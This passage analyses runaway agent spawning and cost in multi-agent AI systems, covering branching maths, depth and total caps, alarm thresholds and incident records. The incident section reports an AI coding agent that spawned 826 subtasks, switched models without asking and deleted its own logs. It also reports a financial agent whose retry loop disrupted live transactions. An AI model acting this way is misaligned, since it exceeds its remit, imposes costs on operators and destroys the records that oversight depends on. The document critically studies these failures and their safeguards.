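A shorter derivation gives the same result. Let T be the expected total number of agents in a run. A run consists of the root plus, on average, m branches, each of which is itself a run of expected size T. So T = 1 + mT, which gives T = 1/(1 − m) when m is below 1. The expected total is 2 agents when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Molly Wang, 2026) applies the formula to a narrower count, the authority reproduction number, which covers only subagents that also receive power to take irreversible actions.

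When m is exactly 1, each level has one agent on average, so the expected total is infinite. Each run still ends with probability 1, provided the number of subagents varies. Most runs end quickly, but rare, very large runs make the average infinite. *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes* (Sornette, Lippiello and Petrillo, 2026) gives the standard result that the probability of a total of S agents falls in proportion to 1/S^1.5. If the number of subagents follows a Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts, about 8 per cent of runs exceed 100 agents and 0.8 per cent exceed 10,000.

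Above 1, some runs never end. Suppose each agent starts two subagents with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, so that m is 1.2. Let q be the probability that a run ends. It ends if the root starts no subagents, or if it starts two and both of their branches end:

q = 0.4 + 0.6q².

The solutions are 2/3 and 1, and the smaller is correct. A third of runs therefore grow until something outside stops them. The other two thirds average only five agents, so an operator who looked at finished runs would see nothing unusual.

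*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports this kind of growth in a simulated world where language-model agents could gather resources and reproduce. When resources were plentiful, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. That part of the study used only GPT-4o mini because unrestricted growth made model calls prohibitively expensive. The agents were not delegating tasks, so the result can't be used to estimate m in ordinary work.

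### Why averages mislead near 1

The expected total hides how much runs vary, and the variation increases sharply as m approaches 1. Let V be the variance of the total and σ² the variance of the number of subagents that one agent starts. V has two parts. The m branches each vary in size, which contributes mV, and the number of branches also varies, which contributes σ²T². Solving V = mV + σ²T² with T = 1 / (1 − m) gives

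V = σ² / (1 − m)³.

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. With m = 0.9, V is therefore 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, and the standard deviation is 30 agents around a mean of 10.

Very few of these runs are close to the average size. The root starts no subagents in 41 per cent of them, and more than half contain at most two agents. About 1.7 per cent of runs contain more than 100 agents, but those runs account for nearly a third of all the agents started. Molly Wang therefore warns that a control based on a tree's expected size cannot replace one that tracks the tree as it grows.

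Small samples are unreliable for the same reason. An average over 100 runs has a standard error of 3 agents, and reducing that to 1 takes 900 runs. A small error in m also causes a large error in the expected total in this range, since the total is 10 agents when m is 0.9 and 20 when m is 0.95.

### Depth limits and total caps

Most agent systems limit recursion by depth. If every agent above the limit starts b subagents, a run with d levels below the root contains 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ agents. With four levels, three subagents per agent gives 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents, while ten gives 11,111 and one gives 5. The depth limit alone is thus a poor predictor of what a run will cost.

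The table below gives the default limits in five systems. OpenAI's *Subagents* lists the limits for Codex, and Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists those for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *EffGen* (2026) describes a framework for agents that use small language models. OpenClaw is an open-source agent program, and its nesting limit comes from its documentation page *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

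| System | Levels below the root | Subagents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 |
| EffGen | 3 | 5 |
| Recursive Agent Harnesses | 3 | No fixed limit |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 for each parent |

None of these settings limits the total number of agents. If every OpenClaw agent above the bottom level started five subagents once, the run would contain 3,906 agents. The total could be higher, because the limit of five covers only active subagents, and a parent can start more as earlier ones finish. OpenClaw also gives each subagent that directs others its own allowance instead of a share of the root's.

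Limiting how many agents run at once caps the rate of compute use but not the total. If 20 agents can run at once and each takes ten minutes, a run can get through 2,880 agents in a day. OpenAI recommends leaving the Codex depth limit at 1 unless a task specifically needs recursion. It warns that a higher limit can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated fan-out, and that the cap on simultaneous agents does not remove this risk.

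A cap on the total number of agents works for any value of m. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* sets a cap of 1,000 agents per run, whose stated purpose is to prevent runaway loops. A run can then use at most 1,000 times the compute of its most compute-intensive agent, so each agent's own loop also needs a limit.

In the Poisson example with m = 0.9, a depth limit of four levels reduces the average run from 10 agents to 4.1 and interrupts about 20 per cent of runs. A total cap of 11 agents reduces the average to 4.0 and interrupts about 16 per cent. The two limits have similar effects, but only the cap guarantees a maximum number of agents per run.

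A depth limit can also exclude useful work. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that a model able to call itself to any depth can solve problems that no method confined to a single context of the same size can solve. With only one level of recursion, it can match the best single-context method but not exceed it. Solving the harder problems may take a depth that grows exponentially with the working memory in each context, and the model may repeat many subtasks unless it stores their results. A cap on total agents would stop such a run too, since a chain a million levels deep needs a million agents, but it lets a run use its allowance on depth or breadth as the task requires.

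There is little evidence on how much depth helps in practice. Daren Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, raised the depth of recursive language models from one to two. On Oolong, DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 42.1 to 33.7 per cent and Kimi K2 from 60 to 55. On a simple search task, DeepSeek took an average of 89 seconds at depth one and 344.5 at depth two, although its token use fell from 25,200 to 20,100. Wang suggests that some runs crashed early or stalled in loops that used few tokens. Each condition had a single run of 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop on Oolong amounts to fewer than two correct answers. The results are a reason to measure the benefit of depth before adding it, but not to rule it out. *AgentSpawn* (2026) proposes a limit of three levels because coordination overhead may outweigh the benefit of further levels, and leaves limits that adapt to the task as an open problem.

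### An agent that delegates everything

The total cap works worst when each agent passes its whole task to one subagent. Every agent then starts exactly one other, so m is 1 with no variation. This is the only case in which a run with m = 1 never ends on its own, and no agent in the chain does any work. If each agent's first prompt is 10,000 tokens, a cap of 1,000 agents would stop the chain only after 10 million input tokens.

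A depth limit handles this much better. With three levels below the root, the chain stops at four agents. Claude Code also removes the tool for starting subagents from any subagent at the limit, so that subagent has to do the work itself. A system that uses both kinds of limit can stop a useless chain early and still control how much compute a wide tree uses.

Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, try to prevent endless chains of delegation without setting a depth limit. Their system, Lossless Context Management, organises the memory of a coding agent called Volt. When a subagent wants to start another, it must state which work it will hand over and which it will keep. If it can't name anything to keep, the system rejects the request and tells the subagent to do the work itself. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that each handover must therefore make the task smaller, so the chain has to end.

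That follows if the task shrinks by a definite amount each time. A subagent that has eight files, keeps one and passes on seven can begin a chain of at most eight agents. A task like "Find the cause of this fault" has no files or similar units to count down. A subagent could keep only the job of checking the answer and hand over everything else, and the next one could do the same. The rule requires a subagent to describe the work it keeps, which is weaker than requiring it to measure that work.

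The rule exempts the root and read-only subagents, which can't start others. It also exempts agents that split their work into parallel tasks, on the grounds that siblings don't form a chain. But if an agent gives two subagents almost the whole task and each of them does the same, the number of agents doubles at every level. Even when the work is divided sensibly and delegation is guaranteed to end, a run can use an unreasonable amount of compute. For example, halving a list of 1,024 files until each agent has one file takes ten levels and 2,047 agents.

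Ehrlich and Blackman report no excessive or runaway delegation in their evaluation and conclude that the rule is sufficient in practice. The evaluation used one set of Oolong tasks, with texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Volt handled the long texts mainly through a tool that sends each item to a model in a single call, without starting a subagent, so the tests may rarely have required nested delegation. The paper does not report how often subagents tried to delegate or how often the system blocked them, or include a comparison without the rule. Zero cases would be weak evidence even in a more demanding test, since 300 independent tasks without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 per cent. The rule is a low-overhead safeguard, but these results don't justify removing other limits.

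### Where the model departs from real runs

The Galton–Watson process assumes that each agent behaves independently of its siblings, but real siblings often use the same model, tools and instructions. In Claude Code's workflows, agents with matching settings also start with an identical stretch of prompt, which lets them share cached computation. A faulty instruction that makes one agent delegate too much will therefore probably affect its siblings too.

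Suppose m is 0.5 in 95 per cent of runs, but a shared fault raises it to 1.5 in the rest. The average m is 0.55, which would imply a mean run size of about 2.2 agents. But m is above the threshold of 1 in one run in twenty, and if the number of agents each agent spawns follows a Poisson distribution, more than half of those runs would never end by themselves. The average is misleading here because the fault raises m for every agent in an affected run.

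Spawning also depends on the task and on how far delegation has already gone. In the example from Lumer and colleagues, one parent starts 1,772 subagents, which may have no reason to start any more. If they don't, the ratio over the whole run is 1,772 / 1,773, or 0.999, which is close to the threshold even though the run has only one level and ends as planned. Delegation can also reinforce itself. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) models the spread of claims through groups of language-model agents, where active claims tend to generate more activity. Cascades with early momentum are more likely to persist, until limits on agents, context and task depth stop them.

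Different kinds of agent may also have different ratios. Sornette and colleagues, who study earthquakes, show that cascades passing from one type of event to another can become very large before they die out. For example, planners might start researchers, which start testers. Each agent starts 0.9 others of its own kind on average, and each planner or researcher also starts 0.5 of the next kind. One planner leads to 10 planners in total, counting itself. They start 5 researchers, who become 50, and those start 25 testers, who become 250. The expected total is 310 agents, compared with 10 for a single type with m = 0.9. Planners and researchers each start 1.4 subagents on average, but the run ends because no agent starts one of an earlier kind. An operator would need a separate ratio for each pair of types to see this.

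Even with a perfect record of the call tree, m is easy to miscalculate. Every agent except the root is a subagent, so a run of N agents has N − 1 subagents, and dividing subagents by agents always gives less than 1. For a finished run, this ratio depends only on the number of agents. It is 10/11, or 0.91, for the eleven-agent tree in the previous section, and it would be the same for a chain of eleven agents. Pooling many finished runs gives 1 − 1/(average number of agents per run), which adds no information beyond that average.

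In a live run, the same calculation gives too low a ratio because the newest agents have not had time to delegate. Suppose every agent starts two subagents and the third level below the root has just appeared. The run contains 15 agents, 14 of them subagents, so the calculation gives 14 / 15, or 0.93. Only seven agents have had time to start others, and 14 / 7 gives the correct value of 2. An alarm set to go off when the uncorrected ratio passed 1 would not go off, even though the number of agents doubled at each level.

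Counting only finished agents tends to underestimate the branching ratio m. Parents often wait for their subagents, so the first agents to finish are mostly those that started no others. A better method is to wait until the agents at a given level can no longer start others, then calculate a separate ratio for that level. That ratio may still change, because Claude Code can resume a finished subagent, which may then delegate again. The number of agents started so far needs no such correction, so a system can cap the total while m is still uncertain.

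## How much agent costs vary when nothing is wrong

A cap on agents or tokens stops useful work if it is set too low, so an operator choosing one needs to know how large healthy runs get. The operator also needs to know this to spot a runaway run, meaning one whose spending keeps growing without matching progress and which nothing inside it will stop. Such a run stands out only if healthy runs rarely cost as much.

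### Repeating the same task

In the coding study by Bai and colleagues, eight models each attempted 500 problems four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Runs on the same problem differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, but on average a model's most expensive run on a problem cost about twice as much as its cheapest.

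The spread appears much smaller in a later study, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026), which tested a newer model, Kimi K3, on five problems from the same benchmark. Each problem had twelve written descriptions, and the model attempted each description fifteen times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for 2,700 runs in total. The typical geometric standard deviation between repeats, which measures spread as a ratio, was 1.34. If the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the repeats of a run that typically costs $1 would cost between 75 cents and $1.34.

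The typical figures in the two studies nearly agree. With a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the factor of two that Bai and colleagues found. The factor of 30, which Smékal reads as a difference between identical repeats, is harder to explain. Eight models and 500 problems give 4,000 sets of four runs, and if every set had a spread of 1.34, the widest gap within any set would be only a factor of about 5.5. Costs for some problems or models must therefore vary far more than they did in Smékal's study.

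The choice of tasks probably accounts for part of this. Kimi K3 solved four of Smékal's five problems at least 98 per cent of the time, whereas all eight models in the larger study failed on 100 of its 500 problems. Bai and colleagues also found that the problems that used the most tokens varied most from run to run. Smékal stopped every run at 120 turns or $4, which removes the most extreme costs. The 1.34 figure is also a median, so half the settings varied more than that.

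When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive runs still succeeded about as often as the middle ones, so an operator who stops them may lose successful runs. Smékal found this by accident when an initial limit of 60 turns cut off 112 runs. When Smékal repeated those runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 of them succeeded.

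### Differences between tasks, settings and models

Costs vary more between tasks than between repeats. The cheapest of Smékal's five problems had a median cost of 11 cents and the most expensive $1.16. Raising the thinking effort from low to maximum increased the average cost of a run from 12 cents to 56 cents. Replacing a full description with a short statement of what the user needed raised costs by about 30 per cent overall, but by 13 per cent on one problem and 115 per cent on another.

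Token use also depends on the model. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 on average. Models also tend to use more tokens when they are failing. Compared with problems that every model solved, GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on problems that no model solved, while Kimi K2 used about two million extra. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise when a task is hopeless and stop.

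People are poor judges of which tasks will be expensive. Software engineers estimated how long each of the 500 problems would take a professional, but their estimates correlated only weakly with token use. About 7 per cent of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

Benchmarks leave out the mix of small and large jobs in everyday work. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. A session is one continuing conversation with an agent and may contain many requests. The costs below are what the tokens would have cost at the providers' list prices.

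| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per session | $9.70 | $0.61 | $13.40 | $178 |
| Cost per request | $1.01 | $0.33 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| Tool calls per request | 10.8 | 2 | 30 | 113 |
| Model calls prompted by tool results, per request | 7.8 | 1 | 20 | 86 |

Call amplification averages about 20 model and tool calls per request, but most requests need only a few. The average session costs 16 times as much as the median one. The developers were recording their own work on research software, so other workplaces may have a different mix of sessions. Some of the largest sessions may also have been faulty, which is hard for others to check because the published data leave out the text of messages and tool results.

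Some of the variation has little to do with what the agent does. If a user takes a long break, the provider may discard the cached computation and have to reprocess the whole conversation. Cache misses made providers reprocess 3.8 times as many tokens as users and tools newly added. Prices also matter, because output's share of the cost can differ greatly from its share of the tokens. In Smékal's experiment, output made up under 3 per cent of the tokens but 51 per cent of the cost. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, it accounted for 11 per cent of the cost. An alarm based on dollars will therefore flag different runs from one based on tokens.

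### What delegation ordinarily costs

According to Anthropic's guide to managing Claude Code costs, agent teams use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the team members work in plan mode. In plan mode, an agent explores the problem and proposes an approach before changing anything. The guide also describes token use as roughly proportional to team size, so the factor of seven can't hold for every team.

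The way a team is organised also affects its cost. *RoboTeam* (2026) compared four agent systems that used the same OpenAI model to control groups of robot arms. Each system completed between 27 and 29 tasks. On the median task, the three multi-agent systems were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as the single agent, but they used more tokens. One of the three delegated only when agents could share the work. Of the other two, the hierarchy used 1.9 times as many tokens as that system, and the team without a leader used 1.7 times as many. The hierarchy exchanged 471 messages on the median task and the leaderless team exchanged 421, compared with 184 for the system that delegated selectively.

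*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports an even wider range. Coordination overhead was 58 per cent above the single-agent baseline when agents worked independently, 263 per cent for a decentralised team, 285 per cent for a centralised one and 515 per cent for a hybrid of the two. The paper describes this overhead both as messages exchanged and as computational cost, so these percentages may not be increases in tokens.

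A comparison of agent costs can rank systems in the wrong order if their tasks differ. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs, but most of the single-agent tasks belonged to the benchmark's most token-intensive category. A normal range for multi-agent work based on those averages would be far too low for a team of agents doing the harder tasks.

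Delegation can also add costs that are easy to miss when the root agent checks on its subagents. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session with four subagents. Three of them ran in parallel for about 12, 5.5 and 7 minutes, finishing in 12 minutes work that would have taken about 25 in sequence. But the root agent twice checked on a subagent with a tool that returned the subagent's full transcript, which was tens of thousands of tokens long. Those transcripts stayed in the root agent's context, so it resent them with every later call. If a check adds 30,000 tokens and the root agent then makes 40 more calls, it sends 1.2 million extra input tokens.

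The root agent judged that these checks had cost more than its subagents' duplicated work. Garg had no per-call token counts and treats that ranking as a hypothesis. The run times are the only measurements, and they come from one session.

When agents stay open and message each other, turns started by agents can use more tokens than turns started by people. SoluTerminal (2026), in *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other*, reports that turns started by another agent's message made up 57 per cent of its Claude usage from 1 to 8 November, measured in weighted token units rather than dollars. Turns started by people made up about 20 per cent, and SoluTerminal does not say what started the rest. The agents sent each other about 7,800 messages in eight days, some of which repeated information other agents already had.

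Such messages are expensive because the agents receiving them often have long contexts. The median turn started by another agent began with about 500,000 tokens of context. At the prices that Zhu and colleagues list for recent Claude Opus models, rereading that much context in a single call costs $0.25 if the context is cached and $2.50 if it is not. A one-line message can therefore cost ten times as much if the receiving agent has been idle long enough for its cache to expire.

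SoluTerminal's figure covers one week at one company, which makes software for running several coding agents at once and had its own agents do the counting. The week may also not have been normal. Merged code changes fell from 33 a day to about 12 in an overlapping period, which an internal review partly blamed on agents waiting for other agents' permission. The company also had a disk failure and a day of filming that week. The 57 per cent is evidence that agent-started work can make up most of a bill without anyone noticing, but it doesn't establish what share is usual.

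### Why a multiple of the average makes a poor alarm

A simple alarm could go off when a run costs, for example, ten times the average, which would be $97 for the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded. More than 1 per cent of those sessions cost about $178 or more, so the alarm would have gone off at least 40 times. But the median session, at 61 cents, could have grown to almost 160 times its cost without setting it off.

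Applying the alarm to single requests helps, because a conversation no longer sets it off just by being long. The threshold of ten times the average is then $10.10, and fewer than 1 per cent of requests cost that much. But a 33-cent request could still grow thirtyfold before the alarm went off. Lowering the threshold to five times the average would still let that request grow fifteenfold, and the alarm would go off for an ordinary agent team that used seven times as much as an average request.

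The average is unstable. The most expensive 1 per cent of sessions accounted for at least 18 per cent of all spending, and without them the average would fall from $9.70 to $8 or less. A few runaway runs would raise the average and make the alarm less sensitive to the next one. A shift towards more expensive work would do the same. If a tenth of an operator's single-agent runs became team runs at seven times the cost, the average would rise by 60 per cent, and so would the alarm threshold, even for small jobs.

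Multiples of the median work much better as warning levels among runs of the same kind. In Smékal's data, the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so cheap and expensive settings had a similar relative spread. If the logarithms of cost follow a bell curve with a spread of 1.34, only about 1 run in 110 would cost more than twice the median, and about 1 in 11,000 more than three times. The second figure is unreliable because real costs evidently have more extreme values than this curve predicts, as the factor of 30 in the earlier study shows. Three times the median is still a reasonable warning level for repeats of one well-understood task, but it would flag more than one in ten of the mixed requests that Zhu and colleagues recorded.

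### Setting thresholds by task type or percentile

Setting a threshold for each type of task requires defining the types by the factors that affect cost. The evidence above suggests that these are the model, the thinking effort, the kind of task and whether the agent works alone or in a team. Human estimates of difficulty add little. Finer categories make each threshold more accurate but leave fewer past runs to base it on.

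A percentile threshold doesn't assume that costs follow a particular distribution, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose an operator wants a limit that at most 1 per cent of normal runs will exceed, and sets it at the highest cost seen so far. After n independent runs, the probability that this limit is high enough is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent only at 299 runs. If 5 per cent of runs may exceed the limit, 59 runs are enough. With five kinds of task, three effort levels and two models, an operator would need almost 9,000 runs to set all thirty limits at the stricter level, and would have to collect more for each new model.

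An alarm set at the 99th percentile of cost flags 1 per cent of normal runs. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' study made about 39,000 requests, so the alarm would have gone off about 390 times, or between once and twice a day. If one request in 10,000 were a runaway, about four of those alarms would be real. That rate may be acceptable for a notification that someone can check in a minute. An automatic stop needs a higher limit, because stopping a normal run may throw away work that was about to succeed.

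An operator with little history could instead try to predict each run's cost, but asking the agent for an estimate is not enough. Bai and colleagues had models inspect a problem and estimate their own token use before starting. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, so the estimates accounted for no more than about 15 per cent of the variation. Every model also tended to guess too low, so a limit based on those guesses would interrupt many normal runs. Two of the older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on predicting as on doing the task.

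A cheap trial run makes a task's cost easier to predict. Smékal used four of the five problems to learn how cost changes with effort and description, then ran the fifth once at low effort, for 11 cents. The trial run reduced the typical error in predicting the fifth problem's cost at other settings from 161 per cent to 36 per cent. Multiplying the prediction by 1.9 covered the actual cost in 90 per cent of settings. That margin applies to a setting's average cost, so a limit on individual runs would have to be higher because repeated runs vary in cost. The method also requires running the task twice, which is impractical if the task sends emails or changes a live system.

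Forecasts can also improve as a run proceeds. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model on records from a collection of 11,712 agent runs on 240 tasks. The model predicts a range that should contain the final token count 90 per cent of the time. On new tasks, the range contained the true figure 82 per cent of the time before the run began and 91 per cent once it was under way. The range was also about half as wide during the run. One of the more useful inputs during a run was the number of calls without progress, which a spending limit does not take into account.

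The forecasts depend on records of similar work. On a new type of task, they were less accurate than the agents' own estimates until Ouyang and colleagues added 20 example tasks of that type. The researchers also tested using the forecasts to decide when to stop runs, by replaying 288 recorded coding runs under seven budgets. Stopping by forecast used 21 per cent fewer tokens than a fixed token limit and let the same share of runs finish. Runs that finished did not necessarily solve the problem, so the saving in tokens per correct answer could be larger or smaller.

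## Recorded cases of runaway cost

Public records show that agent runs sometimes go badly wrong, which is why limits and alarms are worth the trouble. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents in which an agent overran its expected cost. The incidents date from 2023 to April 2026 and come from 21 frameworks and related tools that developers use to build agents. The catalogue has another 47 entries that support the pattern but are not incidents. In 28 of them, a framework's developers acknowledged that it had no working budget control. Another 14 are requests for such a control, and 5 are borderline.

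The catalogue shows which failures recur. Individual cases, most of them described by the person who paid, give a better idea of which ratios would have risen and how soon.

### What the catalogue contains

Khan took the entries from GitHub issues, the public threads where users report problems with a project. Khan began with agent projects that at least 1,000 GitHub users had bookmarked, and kept those that had a setting for cost or tokens or an existing issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched the issues for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". To enter the catalogue, an issue had to report a loss or an increase in tokens, describe how the failure happened, or include an acknowledgement from the developers.

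Khan sorted the entries into eight groups by mechanism. The counts cover all 110 entries, including the feature requests, so they are not counts of incidents.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that are missing or hard to see | 22 | 9 |
| Context growth | 13 | 7 |
| Storage growth | 13 | 5 |
| Missing or broken budget controls | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
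| Provider settings that the framework drops | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

In one retry case, a user wanted to turn off retries after timeouts, but the software ignored the setting that should have limited them. In four reports about the Pydantic AI framework, usage figures were missing or wrong, which made costs hard to see. The most extreme case of context growth was in Mastra, where a component that observes the agent's work sent up to two million tokens in a single call. Context growth can also be deliberate, as in smolagents, whose developers chose not to shorten the record of earlier steps because doing so could introduce errors nobody would notice.

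Existing budget controls can be crude. When a user asked what happens after an agent built with OpenAI's Agents SDK reaches its turn limit, a maintainer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now." A typical fault in the delegation group is that several subagents check a shared budget before any of them has recorded its spending, so they all go ahead. Among the media problems, one image converted to text and placed in a LangChain prompt came to 254,201 tokens, about 31 times the model's limit.

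The reported losses are small. The largest, about $2,150 from one user, makes up most of the catalogue's total. Another user lost $235 in four days when Claude Code kept compacting its context in a loop. Many entries give no amount. The catalogue calls a case "confirmed" if a user reported symptoms that others could reproduce, which does not require checking the bill.

Developers often fixed faults quickly once someone complained. They fixed the Claude Code loop in two days and several other faults within a day. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but the method was unlikely to find one because people don't open issues about limits that worked.

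### How far the labels can be trusted

A second person labelled the entries without seeing Khan's labels. An entry's status could be a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a statement by the developers or a feature request. The two raters agreed on the status of 89 per cent of entries. Khan calculated a Cohen's kappa of 0.837 for status, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters had the most trouble with feature requests, because a question such as "Can we control this?" may be either a request or a complaint.

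This result doesn't directly confirm the figure of 63. Of the 110 entries, 82 have one of the two bug labels, but Khan picked out the confirmed incidents in a separate grouping that the second rater did not test. Another reader might therefore arrive at a different number, though dozens of the entries clearly describe real faults.

For the eight mechanisms, kappa was only 0.44. If the second rater used each group about as often as Khan did, the two agreed on roughly 53 per cent of entries. They were fairly consistent about hidden costs and media problems but much less so about the rest, because some cases fit more than one group. The retry case above is both a retry loop and a dropped setting, and an agent that repeats itself while directing others could belong under retries or delegation. Khan therefore treats the groups as exploratory, and the table is not good evidence that retry loops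 are about two and a half times as common as delegation faults.

### Why it cannot show how common overruns are

Khan selected projects partly because they already showed signs of overruns, then searched them for words that describe the problem. The 63 incidents found this way can establish that overruns recur in software written by separate teams, but not how common they are, since that requires a denominator such as the total number of runs.

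The number of entries isn't a reliable numerator either. One entry describes a Claude Code loop that at least ten other reports also described, so a single entry can represent many affected users. Most people who lose a few dollars probably never report it, and companies may keep large losses private. The search also excluded products whose code is not public. The yearly totals rose from 18 entries in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, but the number of people using agents also rose.

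To reduce the selection problem, Khan also examined 20 agent projects chosen by popularity, without a cost-related filter. Twelve had at least one qualifying issue (60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 40 to 77 per cent). This is better evidence that the problem is widespread among popular projects. However, the figure is a share of projects rather than runs, and a project with millions of users counts even if only one of them had the problem. One person classified all the issues, and had so far read only the title and first comment of most of the qualifying ones.

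The catalogue also ends in April 2026, two months before Codex gained the mode that lets it start subagents without being asked. Its 11 delegation entries may therefore be of little use for understanding current systems.

### One prompt and 826 subagents

In July 2026, a Codex user asked for a check of one product module's interface. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent created 826 child tasks and switched to a more capable model without asking. The work spread from the interface to login systems, security audits and release preparation, and cost an estimated $78,000.

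The number of subagents would have been the first measure to rise. A warning at the twentieth subagent, already a lot for an interface check, would have come when less than 3 per cent of the tasks had started, though how many minutes that would have taken is unknown. The branching ratio would have helped much less, because over a finished run it depends only on the number of agents. Even a cap on the total number of agents has to suit the task, since the limit of 1,000 in Claude Code's workflows would not have stopped this run.

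Cross attributes the spread to the lack of a limit on recursion or steps. A depth limit might not have helped, because one agent can start 826 others at a single level.

The $78,000 cost is an estimate, not a billed amount, and it is hard to reconcile with the token figures. Local counters for one group of 104 tasks alone totalled about 147.9 billion tokens. Even if the other 722 tasks had cost nothing, $78,000 would work out to only 53 cents per million tokens. For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* (2026) describes a real bill. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, posted a dashboard showing 603 billion tokens for $1.3 million, or about $2.16 per million. At that price, the 104 tasks would have cost about $320,000. Perhaps nearly all the tokens were cached, or the local counters counted some of them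 several times.

Steinberger's bill is also a reason not to judge runs by their size. It covered 30 days in which a team of three deliberately ran about 100 Codex agents, which made 7.6 million requests while reviewing code and looking for security faults. The bill, which OpenAI paid, was more than sixteen times the estimate in the July case, but nothing suggests that the spending was out of control.

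Cross's article is second-hand and inconsistent about whether the test version was the model or the Codex program. Cross also reports that the agent deleted most of its own logs, leaving about 2,550 older threads without a detailed record. Those logs would have been the best evidence of who or what deleted them. The OpenAI responses that Cross describes concern other incidents. To investigate such a run, an operator needs a copy of the call tree stored where the agent can't change it.

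OpenAI has confirmed a milder problem of the same kind. In June 2026, Codex users complained that they were reaching their usage limits unusually fast. The head of Codex said that automatic code reviews and subagents had sometimes run more often than necessary, because they could start twice or retry too aggressively after an error, as dev.ua reported, citing Business Insider. OpenAI fixed the problem and reset everyone's limits. Both the number of subagents and the attempts per call would have risen, although each user would have seen only a modest increase. OpenAI could have detected the problem sooner by comparing average amplification across all users before and after each software update.

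### Repeating work that cannot succeed

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that reconciled accounts at a financial company. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It then tried repeatedly to correct the record, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions, because it had permission to write to the billing databases. Churchill's account comes from Help Net Security's coverage of a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant.

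Call amplification would have risen almost immediately. At a steady rate, 15,000 calls in an hour is more than four a second. Only 1 per cent of the coding requests that Zhu and colleagues recorded involved more than 113 tool calls, and this agent would have passed that number within half a minute, after spending about $380. Each further minute would have cost over $800. Alerting an engineer who took ten minutes to respond would have saved most of the money, but the run would still have cost more than $8,000, so a run this fast needs an automatic stop.

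Retry amplification might not have risen, because the agent may have written a slightly different correction each time. Software that looks for identical requests would then count 15,000 new requests. Counting consecutive failures on the same record would work better and could have raised an alarm at the third or fourth attempt.

The calls averaged about $3.30 each, which is very high for a model call unless the prompt was extremely long. A single agent waiting for each answer would also struggle to make four such calls a second. Some of the calls may have run in parallel or gone to other paid services. The company is anonymous, so outsiders can't check its bill or find out what a normal reconciliation costs.

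Smaller cases of repetition are easier to find. A journalist at Semafor asked Codex to revive an ambitious project on a remote computer, and the agent, left unattended, repeatedly reviewed the same data and ran up a bill of just under $500. Codex later explained that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally", but a model's explanation of an earlier failure is weak evidence of the cause. In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, another user, Doom666, reports losing an entire weekly allowance and suggests that Codex ask for confirmation after a long period without progress. In the journalist's case, repeated views of the same files would probably have been the earliest sign of the problem. Total cost would have been a late sign, because ordinary sessions can also cost hundreds of dollars.

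An agent can repeat itself even when every call succeeds. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes this happening when Codex waits for another program while in goal mode, which keeps the agent working towards a set goal. The software starts the model again 0.03 seconds after each turn ends, and the model checks whether the other program has finished. Every check rereads a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens. With 300,000 tokens of context, twenty checks use six million input tokens, even if nothing has changed.

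In the company's archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of all input tokens. People presumably choose goal mode for longer jobs, so not all of that was waste. Calls per agent would have risen during each wait, with no errors, retries or extra subagents to explain the increase. An operator could see the problem after a few identical checks by comparing the number of calls with the number of changes detected.

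### Copied context

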